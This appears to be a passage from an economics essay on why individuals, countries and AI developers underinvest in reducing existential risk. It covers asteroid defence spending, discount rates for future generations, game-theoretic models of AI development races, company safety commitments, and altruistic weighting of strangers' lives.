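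Chevalier generously estimates total American spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion, including the 2022 mission in which NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She guesses that the programme halved the danger. Over ten years, this lowers the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population by about 12 in a million, which saves some 4,000 lives on average. The United States therefore paid about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. If it could have saved more lives at that price, it spent far too little.

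Her estimate is rough because it counts an asteroid that could destroy one city as if it would kill every American. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million per life, still far below $7.5 million. Since the estimate includes only American lives, the United States seems to have stopped well short of its own private optimum, while externalities would explain only why it didn't go beyond that optimum. Relying on other countries would have been a reason to stop early, but Europe spends about half as much per person and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

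Public indifference is also an unlikely explanation, since only 9% of Americans surveyed in 2023 thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that they cannot judge whether spending on a very unlikely event is adequate.

Leigh gives five reasons for underinvestment in survival, and only some of them are externalities in the usual sense. Countries free-ride on one another, and firms profit from dangerous capabilities while the benefits of safeguards go partly to rivals. In both cases, the interests of one actor differ from those of all living people. The third reason is that future generations cannot vote or pay for protection, so the interests of the living can differ from those of their descendants. The other two are that governments may underestimate a danger with no track record,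 and that voters rarely reward them for preventing a disaster. These could make a country do less than is best even for its own citizens, as the United States appears to have done with asteroids.

Voters face an externality too. A voter who spends a month learning about existential risk bears the whole burden, but her better-informed vote has almost no effect on her own safety. Leigh notes that people therefore have little private reason to pay attention.

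### Counting people not yet born

Jones includes one future generation of the same size as the present population, and values each life in it twice as much as the remaining life of an average adult. The total stake more than triples, but optimal spending on reducing the risk slightly less than doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Spending grows more slowly than the stake because each additional dollar removes less risk, and because people value consumption more as they have less of it.

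The amount all later generations add to the stake depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which people reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. Suppose a generation equal in size and value to the present one follows every 30 years forever. The last column of the table applies the resulting stakes to the hundred-country example.

| Yearly discount rate | What later generations add to the stake of the living | Increase in the social optimum |
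|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 times | $26 billion |
| 1% | 2.9 times | $135 billion |
| 0.1% | 33 times | $352 billion |

In that example, the gap between a single country's private optimum and the optimum for all living people was $461 billion. The gap between the optimum for all living people and the optimum for all generations is larger than that only if counting people not yet born raises the total stake more than a hundredfold.

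Economists often discount income by 3% to 5% a year, but Leigh thinks such rates are hard to defend for lives. At 5%, one person alive today outweighs eight billion people living 500 years from now. Economists discount income partly because they expect later people to be richer and to need an extra dollar less, a reason that doesn't apply to the value of those people's lives.

Shulman and Thornley nevertheless advise against basing government policy on the enormous value of future generations. If the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by the living. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would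 reduce existential risk by almost as much.

The hundred-country example supports the view that protecting living people justifies nearly all of the reduction in risk. The social optimum for the living alone cuts the risk from 10% to 0.01%, leaving at most a hundredth of a percentage point to remove for their descendants' sake. But the example assumes that the same measures protect both groups. Refuges that help civilisation recover offer little to most living people, who would pay for them mainly out of concern for future generations. Someone who gives future people enormous weight would also consider the last hundredth of a point very valuable.

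### How danger affects patience

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that awareness of extinction risk can discourage prevention. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), they assume that a person has a constant yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a constant yearly chance M of dying out. A purely selfish person may not live to enjoy a future benefit, so she multiplies its value by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year she must wait, and both risks reduce her patience in the same way.

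Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself has less reason to worry about her own death, because they can enjoy the benefit in her place. If births replace deaths, she multiplies the benefit by only 1 − M for each year of delay, since extinction would end her family line too. If m and M are both 1%, a benefit 30 years away keeps 74% of its value for her and 55% for the selfish person. If neither knew about the extinction risk, it would keep all its value for her and 74% for him.

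Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who learn of a greater danger become more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it, unless they believe that a measure would lower the risk. This is a large exception, since nobody would pay for prevention without believing that. Whether the paradox still holds for people who do believe it depends on what the measure does and whom they care about.

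If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2%, halving it permanently adds about two years to the expected life of a selfish person with a 2% yearly chance of dying from other causes. If the risk is 1%, halving it adds nearly seven years, so learning that the danger is greater gives her a stronger reason to act. A measure that instead removes a fixed 0.1 percentage points adds about two years at the lower risk but only about one at the higher, because the larger remaining risk of extinction leaves her fewer expected years in which to benefit.

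For someone who cares about an unbroken line of descendants, the paradox holds even for halving the risk, because halving a higher risk adds fewer years. At a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity can expect about 500 more years, and halving the risk adds another 500. At 1%, it can expect about 100 years, and halving the risk adds only 100. The argument therefore weakens the case for reducing risk from concern for descendants more than the case from self-interest. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised related doubts about the long-run value of reducing existential risk.

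Impatience from other sources may matter more. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year, though estimates vary greatly. At that rate, survival ten years from now keeps 6% of its value, compared with 90% at Jones's rate of 1%. Even in Jones's model as written, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would then bring everyone combined a benefit worth about 27 cents. People that impatient would do little about distant dangers even if they decided together.

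### When living people prefer to take the risk

Safety can also require the living to give up something they want more than money. Lashkari doubts that spending on AI safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the danger also affect development. Jones had examined that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper published as an article in 2024. In his thought experiment, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone.

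He summarised the results in the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). The acceptable risk depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption fades. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, people would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for the growth. If satisfaction fades faster than that, they would accept 2% or less, because rich people would gain little from consuming more and would rather have more years to enjoy what they already own.

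But rapid growth might also bring cures for cancer and heart disease. If AI cut mortality rates in half, even people who gain little from extra consumption would accept an existential risk of about 25%. A person with 40 years left would have 80 after the cures. Even with a 25% chance of dying immediately, she can expect 60 years. Dying from AI is no worse to her than dying from cancer, so only her total risk of death matters.

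In this thought experiment, a purely selfish person could make the same choice as all living people together, because everyone shares both the danger and the cures. A firm that develops AI has different incentives because it collects profits that others do not share, and Jones notes that AI laboratories do not account for the risk they impose on everyone else. The interests of the living and their descendants also differ. If people spent fifty years making the technology safer, their grandchildren could have both the cures and the lower risk, but many of those who waited would die of the diseases first.

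## When effort means holding back in a race

In the hundred-country example, a country that spends on safety gives up only the money, and each dollar lowers the risk whatever the other countries do. Holding back from a risky activity can mean giving up more and achieving less. Suppose two companies are both ready to release a powerful AI system, and another year of testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If one company tests and the other releases, the careful company loses the market and everyone still faces the 10% risk. If both test, each is as likely to win the market as before, and the risk falls to 5%.

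When a competitor in a race holds back, what it loses and what it gains both depend on what its rivals do. A donor to safety research does not have this problem, because no rival gains what she gives away. Most models of such races concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work, but the same reasoning applies wherever the winner takes most of the prize and everyone shares the danger.

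### Developers would die too

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why someone might release an AI system they knew could kill everyone, themselves included. In one of its examples, a person must either release the largest AI model to date or call off the project. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model threatens humanity. She cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as she cares about her career. One percent of that future is therefore worth less to her than a tenth of her career, and she would lose more than that by calling off the project.

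She takes her own death into account, but nearly all of the harm falls on other people, as with the scientist who considers a risky experiment. Like him, she would refuse if the danger to her own life were high enough, but she would accept far more risk than is best for everyone.

Some developers may accept even more risk because they hope to live longer. A commenter on the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that, for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligent AI quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Jones's calculation about cures for disease implies the same. Decision-makers may also enjoy the benefits before any catastrophe arrives. AI Impacts expects that in many scenarios it would come decades after the decisions that caused it.

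Customers face a weaker version of the same choice. In another example, an AI lawyer costs $100 and a human lawyer costs $10,000. The client believes that handing work to such systems is gradually taking control away from humanity, but her one case adds very little to the problem, and she does not want to pay $9,900 more for a human lawyer.

Coordination problems weaken restraint further. A person who would refuse to use the dangerous system if the decision were hers alone sees little point in refusing if she believes others will use it anyway. Researchers use the race models to study how strong this effect is.

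### How careful the winner will be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

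A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If skill ranges from 0 to μ, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s·e to it. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε. The gain and the loss balance when

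s · e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If μ/(e·n) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), which rises with the number of teams (n) and with enmity (e), and falls as skill matters more (μ).

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race in which μ is 2. This means the largest possible skill gap between two teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

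| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody's skill is known | If each team knows only its own skill | If every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

All of this danger comes from the teams choosing less safety than is socially optimal. Safety's only drawback for a team is that it can lose ground to the others, and if everyone cuts safety equally, nobody's position improves. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 40%. Each then has an 8% chance of building a working AI first, compared with 20% if all five chose complete safety. The teams therefore do worse by their own standards, even without counting the effects on people outside the race.

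Knowledge makes this race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 30%. At that level, the second team would have to drop its safety to zero to overtake the leader, and would gain nothing by it. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could gain by overtaking it.

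Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. When μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

The finding about public information depends on how decisive a lead is. In this model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers races in which a small lead improves the odds without guaranteeing victory. Teams that learn one another's skill may find that they are close and compete harder, or that they are far apart and relax. In less decisive races the second effect is stronger, so publishing everyone's skill makes the race safer than keeping it private. AI developers may not know how decisive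 their race is, so it is hard to say whether secrecy would help.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a different model, in which companies either take precautions or skip them to develop faster. When the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for companies to skip precautions, and when it is high enough, they settle on taking them. Between these levels, in a "dilemma zone", companies skip precautions although their combined payoff would be higher if they all took them. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large compared with the cost of the precautions, the model's payoffs imply that companies would together prefer safety once the risk exceeds about 33%, but would settle on it only above about 78%.

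That zone is wide because an unsafe company loses only its prize in a disaster. If its owners also expected to die in one, the company would become careful at a lower level of risk. But the companies' combined payoff leaves out everyone else, and if it included them, safety would also be worthwhile at a much lower level of risk.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

A larger catastrophe should frighten everybody more, so it might seem that a large enough one would stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two actors compete to deploy AGI, and the race ends when one of them does. The one that deploys, the leader, pays an investment I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader collects a prize V. Otherwise both actors suffer a ruin cost D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

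leader: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower: −(1 − π)·D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)·D, is the same whether an actor leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. The net gain from leading over following is then π·V − I, and the actor prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, however terrible the ruin would be.

In the model, with a 90% chance of safety, an investment of 10 and a ruin cost of 1,000 to each actor, an actor prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 11. It expects to gain from deploying, compared with nobody deploying, only if the prize exceeds 122. The two actors together expect to gain only if the prize exceeds 233, because ruin costs them 2,000 in total.

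| Value of the prize | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival would deploy anyway | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 11 | Hold back | Hold back | Neither deploys |
| 11 to 122 | Hold back | Deploy first | Neither deploys |
| 122 to 233 | Deploy | Deploy first | Neither deploys |
| Above 233 | Deploy | Deploy first | One deploys |

Tan calls the range from 11 to 122 the "suicide region". If the prize is 50, the leader expects to lose 65 and the follower 100. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed.

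Two actors can end up deploying early even if both would like to wait. Suppose both expect the prize to keep growing and plan to deploy when it reaches 122, where the leader breaks even. One of them will then be the follower and expect to lose 100. Each can avoid that risk by deploying a moment earlier, at a tiny loss. The other can reason the same way, so the planned date keeps moving earlier until the prize is only 11. At that point the leader also expects to lose 100, so neither gains by going even earlier. If both expected the prize to stay below 122 forever, this process would never start.

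If the ruin cost rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the threshold for racing stays at 11, while the threshold for a lone actor's gain rises to about 1,122 and the social threshold to about 2,233. A worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which racing is a mistake, but it does not make the actors race harder, because neither has a reason to care about the ruin cost.

The probability of ruin still matters because it also affects the chance of collecting the prize. If the chance of safety falls from 90% to 50%, the threshold for racing rises from 11 to 20, but the social threshold rises from 233 to 2,020. Conversely, more research makes racing less harmful. At 99% safety, the three thresholds are about 10, 20 and 30.

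The model's social threshold counts only the two competitors' gains and losses. If a hundred parties, including the competitors, each stood to lose 1,000, and the others got nothing from the prize, the prize would have to exceed about 11,100 to justify deployment. The threshold would be lower if the benefits spread widely, and would halve if the others together gained as much as the winner.

### A rival who might hold back

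The ruin cost drops out of a developer's decision only if its rival will deploy anyway. Tan compares the AGI race with nuclear war, where an actor that waits faces a different outcome. A country that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy is also deterred, so the threshold for striking rises with the cost of war. With the same numbers as before, that threshold is 122, which is also the threshold for an AGI developer whose rival holds back.

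Real actors are unsure what their rivals will do. If the prize is 50, an actor that deploys has an expected loss of 65, while one that waits loses 100 only if the rival deploys. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance that the rival deploys is above 65%. For deploying first to be better, the prize must exceed 67 if that chance is 50%, or 22 if it is 90%, and both thresholds depend on the ruin cost.

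More competitors make waiting harder. An actor with 21 rivals, each with an independent 5% chance of deploying, faces about a 66% chance that at least one will. If the prize is 50, the actor should deploy first, even though each rival is very likely to hold back.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries can both hold back. Each chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one accelerates alone, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both also suffer a shared loss c.

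A country that accelerates while the other does not raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected prize by 24.

| | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
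| One accelerates alone | 74 for it, 26 for the other | 54 for it, 6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the radio station that costs 150. When the cost is 30, a country that trusts the other to keep a normal pace will do the same, since accelerating would cut its payoff from 60 to 54. If it expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too.

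This result is compatible with the one about the suicide region. If the other country accelerates, a country gains 24 by accelerating too, whether the shared cost is 10 or 30, so the cost doesn't affect its choice, just as in the other model. The cost does matter if the other country holds back. Tan explains the difference by timing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that can still choose whether to race, while the suicide region arises in a race already under way, where each side assumes the other will accelerate. Neither model can show whether today's AI developers are already in such a race.

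A simple formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how much danger is enough to make restraint stable. If winning is worth W, catastrophe costs D, and nothing changes if nobody builds the AI, an actor whose rival holds back should hold back too if the probability of catastrophe is above

W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint makes sense once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post uses this to answer another writer's claim that the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" for restraint to make sense. That claim would be true only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

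Fear of losing to a rival increases the trust that restraint requires, though it doesn't appear in the formula. If a rival's success left the loser worse off by another 50 in the earlier example, waiting would be better only if the chance that the rival deploys were below about 45%, down from 65%. An actor certain of its rival's restraint would still hold back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about the race to superintelligence, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

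Trust may be very hard to achieve. The forum post quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that a treaty would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily, and being months behind might mean being behind forever. According to the post, checking compliance is the hard part. Its formula shows only that each side would want to comply if it were sure the other side would too.

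Even trust would not remove the whole shortfall. When the prize is between 122 and 233, an actor gains by deploying alone even if its rival has credibly committed not to deploy. Doing so imposes an expected loss of 100 on the rival, which is an externality.

Holding back becomes more attractive if a second AI adds its own danger. In the models so far, the first AI determines the outcome. Suppose instead that each system has an independent 10% chance of causing ruin. An actor whose rival deploys anyway then raises the total risk from 10% to 19% by deploying as well. Even if the actor were sure to win the prize as long as nobody caused ruin, the prize would have to exceed about 123 to make deploying worthwhile, compared with 11 before.

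But if both companies are already in the race, they can become less careful when the eventual loser has more effect on safety. Each company's precautions then determine less of the outcome, so it gains less from taking them. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that this moral hazard makes the race more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows. The possibility of a second disaster may therefore keep some companies out of the race while making those that enter more reckless.

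### Racing because others seem less safe

The ruin cost also drops out only if both actors are equally safe. Many developers think they are safer than their competitors, and Tan cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), xAI (Elon Musk) and OpenAI (Sam Altman) as examples. An actor that believes it is safer has an extra incentive to lead, equal to the ruin cost times the difference in safety.

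Even a small difference in perceived safety can decide whether an actor deploys. If an actor thinks its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 90% and its rival's with a probability of 89%, preventing the rival from going first is worth 1% of 1,000, or 10. This equals the cost of the investment, so the actor would be willing to deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. If the difference were ten percentage points, it would deploy even if success brought it a loss of up to 100.

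A higher ruin cost now makes racing worse, because the people who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to win the race. If an actor is right that it is safer than its rival, and the rival would deploy, its racing benefits both. A true difference of one point saves them 20 in expected ruin for an investment of 10. But if each actor believes it is the safer one, both race, and at least one of them is wrong.

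The same calculation can justify restraint. An actor that thinks it is five points less safe than its rival should deploy first only if the prize exceeds about 67. In the model, therefore, modest actors drop out first and confident ones stay in the race, whether or not their confidence is justified.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster that falls short of extinction, would probably not slow the race. People would raise their estimates of the cost of ruin, but actors who think they are as safe as their rivals would ignore the change, and those who think they are safer would hurry. This assumes the disaster changes nothing else. It could also convince an actor that its own system is less safe than it thought, or make a rival's restraint more believable, and either would raise the threshold for deploying. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a rise in the perceived cost from 10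 to 30 would make mutual restraint stable.

### How the prospect of AGI changes the race before it arrives

Countries do not choose a pace once and for all. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries then earn an interim return from their less advanced AI. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

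((1 − p)/p) · ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here C is a country's return in each round while both keep a normal pace, and F is its return if it accelerates alone.

With a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone improves a country's expected payoff from AGI by 14. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, restraint is stable only if a country gets at least 1.6 more per round from the normal pace than from accelerating alone. If that chance falls to 50%, the country must get at least 14 more. Restraint can therefore be in each country's interest while AGI seems distant, then break down as AGI gets closer.

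With a shared cost of 30, the opposite happens. Accelerating now worsens the expected payoff from AGI by 6, so a country will give up some interim profit to avoid accelerating. It will give up at most about 0.7 per round if the chance of AGI arriving is 10%, and at most 6 if the chance is 50%. A country that considers the danger this high has more reason to hold back as AGI gets closer, provided the other country agrees about the danger.

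Countries can also make their restraint conditional. Each might keep a normal pace until the other accelerates, and then accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint leaves each better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration, this threat can keep both at a normal pace. The threat works only if each can detect what the other is doing.

Tan argues that reliable monitoring would ease a race while the rival was far behind, because the leader would know it could take its time. But a country that saw its rival about to succeed might rush to deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. Monitoring would therefore help most early in the race, when the countries may feel the least need for it.

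### What developers' conduct can show

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the usual account of underprovision to AI companies. Speed brings a company market share and a stronger strategic position, while society's ability to withstand shocks benefits many others, so firms invest too little in it. Firms also have a reason to keep their commitments vague, since a precise rule about when to stop would limit what they could do under competitive pressure.

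Companies have nevertheless accepted some limits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such initiatives were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

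A voluntary framework can be in a company's own interest because it may reassure customers or persuade a government that stricter rules are unnecessary. Publishing one also costs little compared with delaying a product. The number of frameworks is therefore weak evidence of whether companies are closer to the social optimum than self-interest would bring them.

Promises to stop are more informative, because keeping them could mean losing the lead. The policies Mengesha reviewed from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included firm commitments to halt, or to withhold a model, if the required safeguards were missing. But Anthropic noted that it could lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without having them in place. Mengesha approves of such conditions when they are stated openly, but points out that this one relaxes a commitment.

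The exception fits the private incentives in the race models well. Between 11 and 122, an actor holds back if its rival does and deploys first if its rival would deploy anyway. The exception less clearly conflicts with the social optimum. In Tan's model, if a rival will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system, holding back alone only changes who wins, without lowering the risk. The social optimum requires both companies to hold back, and one company's restraint contributes to that only if it makes the other's more likely or buys time for safety research.

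The exception could make the other company less likely to hold back. A rival that knows about it can expect any breach to weaken everyone's safeguards. That might deter a rival that fears catastrophe, but one that mainly fears losing might conclude that the agreement will not last and prepare to race. Which effect is stronger depends on what the rival believes.

Cuts to safety work are equally ambiguous. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI, in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. Tan treats this as evidence that companies trade safety for speed. The race models predict such a trade, but a company might also close a team because its leaders have left, or move the work elsewhere. A fall in the company's total safety effort would be better evidence than the closure of one team.

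A developer that stops training a model after an accident, or decides not to release an unreliable one, could be acting purely out of self-interest. An unreliable model can harm the developer's customers and lead to lawsuits, and an AI system that breaks into other organisations' computers might also damage its developer's. A developer with a large lead also loses little by pausing. The decision may still make everyone safer, but it doesn't show that the developer gave weight to other people's safety.

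Self-interested actors can also publicly call for everyone to slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma with a shared loss of 10, each country would rather have both keep a normal pace than have both accelerate, so each would sincerely support a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone. A leading company might also favor an agreement that kept its rivals from catching up. Someone who calls for a collective pause while continuing to race may therefore be sincere, but the call alone is weak evidence of altruism.

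Executives' statements about the danger do not settle what is privately optimal for them either. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and argues that cooperation should be possible by the executives' own standards. At exactly 10%, that follows only if they consider catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and someone who expects winning to bring an extremely long life might not consider it that bad by comparison.

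Outsiders can't easily tell why a company keeps racing. It may expect to gain even if its rivals hold back, or it may expect to lose but fear that a rival will deploy first. It could even be right to deploy, if the prize is large enough to justify the danger to everyone. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to estimate the prize, the chance of ruin and the company's beliefs about its rivals, none of which they can observe directly.

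The clearest evidence that a company was going beyond self-interest would be a pause that harmed the company and mainly protected others. The company would also have to lack a comfortable lead and expect no reward from its rivals, its government or its customers.

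## What altruistic motives change

So far each actor has cared only about its own survival, but most people care at least a little about other people's. Extinction would kill billions of others, so even slight concern for each of them can greatly change how much effort is worthwhile.

### A small weight on eight billion strangers

Let w be the weight a person gives to each other person's survival, relative to her own. If w is 0, she is purely self-interested, and if w is 1, she values a stranger's life as much as hers. When n people each have v at stake, her own stake rises from v to

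v · (1 + w(n − 1))

In the earlier example, a year of work costs $50,000 and has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. That chance is worth one cent to a self-interested person who values her life at $10 million. If she values each stranger's life at one millionth of her own, or $10, the year is worth about $80 to her, because there are eight billion strangers. She breaks even if she values each stranger's life at 1/1,600 of her own, or $6,250.

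Some donors to charity care about that much. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Anyone who gives for that reason values a stranger's life at $5,000 or more. But for $50,000 she could save ten people from malaria, while the year of work saves eight living people on average. Unless she also counts people not yet born, she does slightly more good by buying bed nets.

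When the choice is yes or no, a tiny weight can be enough to change the decision. The scientist who would earn $200,000 from an experiment with a one in a million chance of causing extinction refrains if w is above about one in 400,000, which means valuing a stranger's life at $25. The $2 trillion spacecraft that no country would build alone becomes worthwhile for one of the hundred countries once w is just over 1%. The spacecraft requires a larger weight because there are only 99 other countries to care about.

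Most effort can vary by degree, and in those cases a weight below 1 on others' welfare leaves effort below the socially optimal level. The table applies different weights to the hundred countries with equal stakes.

| Weight on each other country's survival | Total spending | Shortfall | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $230 billion | $461 billion | 1% |
| 1% | $299 billion | $392 billion | 0.5% |
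| 10% | $469 billion | $222 billion | 0.09% |
| 50% | $622 billion | $68 billion | 0.02% |
| 100% | $691 billion | None | 0.01% |

If the actors are eight billion people with $10 million each at stake, rather than countries, they spend nothing at a weight of zero. At a weight of one in 1,000, they want total spending of $438 billion, which would cut the risk from 10% to 0.125%. But the social optimum is $1,129 billion, and the remaining risk is a thousand times the socially optimal level. In a large population, the remaining risk for a weight of w is about 1/w times the optimal one, however many people there are.

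One person's gift can still displace another's. If most people have a weight of one in 1,000 and a few have a weight of 1, the few add to the total only if they can afford to raise it above $438 billion.

### Why altruists vote

A single vote almost never decides a large election, so a self-interested person has little reason to cast one. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) shows that voting can be worthwhile for someone who cares about others. In its model, a person gains p·B − c by voting, where p is the chance that her vote is decisive, B is the benefit if her candidate wins, and c is the cost of going to the polls. B is her own benefit plus the benefit to everyone else times a discount factor that works like w.

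Suppose a million people vote and each of two candidates expects between 47% and 53% of the vote. The chance that one vote decides the result is then about one in 120,000. Even if the result is worth $10,000 to a voter personally, her vote is worth only about 8 cents to her. But suppose she also thinks the better candidate would benefit each of three million residents by $10. The expected benefit of her vote to all the residents together is then $250, which is worth $25 to her if she values a benefit to others at a tenth of a benefit to herself.

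If the electorate and the population were ten times as large, her vote would be a tenth as likely to decide the election, but ten times as many people would benefit. The $250 and the $25 would stay the same, while the 8 cents would shrink to less than one cent. Edlin and colleagues conclude that a rational person who votes in a large election will vote for what she thinks is good for others, even if she is mostly selfish. The same holds for the woman who breaks even on her year of work, since her own survival accounts for one cent of the $50,000.

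The voting example also has a shortfall. Someone who would lose $100 by going to the polls stays home because her vote is worth only $25 to her. By her own estimate, everyone together would be $150 better off if she went.

Low turnout partly corrects itself, because each vote is more likely to be decisive when fewer people vote. In calculations by Edlin and colleagues, turnout stays between 20% and 80% even when the importance of the election varies a hundredfold. Diminishing returns stabilise efforts to prevent extinction in a similar way.

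Survey and turnout data are consistent with the model. In the 2001 British Election Study, 25% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families, while 66% thought it was a good way to get benefits for groups that people care about, such as pensioners. Turnout is also higher in national elections and in close ones. But Edlin and colleagues accept that psychological explanations could account for the turnout pattern just as well, because important and close elections also get the most publicity.

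An extra person on Earth does not make a dollar of safety spending less effective, whereas an extra voter always makes everyone else's vote less likely to be decisive. If the population doubles and total spending stays the same, an altruist's return doubles. If spending doubles too, her return may fall. Under the exponential formula, for example, doubling spending from $230 billion to $461 billion cuts the next dollar's effect on the risk to a tenth, which outweighs the doubling of beneficiaries.

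### When each contribution looks negligible

An altruist who works against extinction multiplies an enormous stake by a tiny probability of making the difference, and some philosophers distrust decisions made that way. If every probability counts, however small, a stranger can persuade someone to hand over her wallet by promising a large enough reward, a case known as Pascal's mugging. She could protect herself by treating very small probabilities as zero.

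Proponents of discounting disagree about where to set the threshold. *Summary*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions two historical proposals. Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, which most people ignore. Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. Bradley Monton, a present-day defender of discounting, thinks people may choose their own threshold within reason, and his is about one in two quadrillion. The woman with a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction would stay at her job under either historical threshold, but Monton's would not affect her decision because her chance is well above it.

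Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting does not defeat the case for protecting the far future. She imagines a donor with $10,000 who can save 2.5 lives through a malaria charity or lower the chance of extinction from AI this century by one in 10 billion. If the donor treats that chance as zero, she gives to the malaria charity however many people might live in the future. (If she counts only the eight billion people alive today, the gift to AI safety saves 0.8 lives on average, so she prefers the malaria charity even without discounting.)

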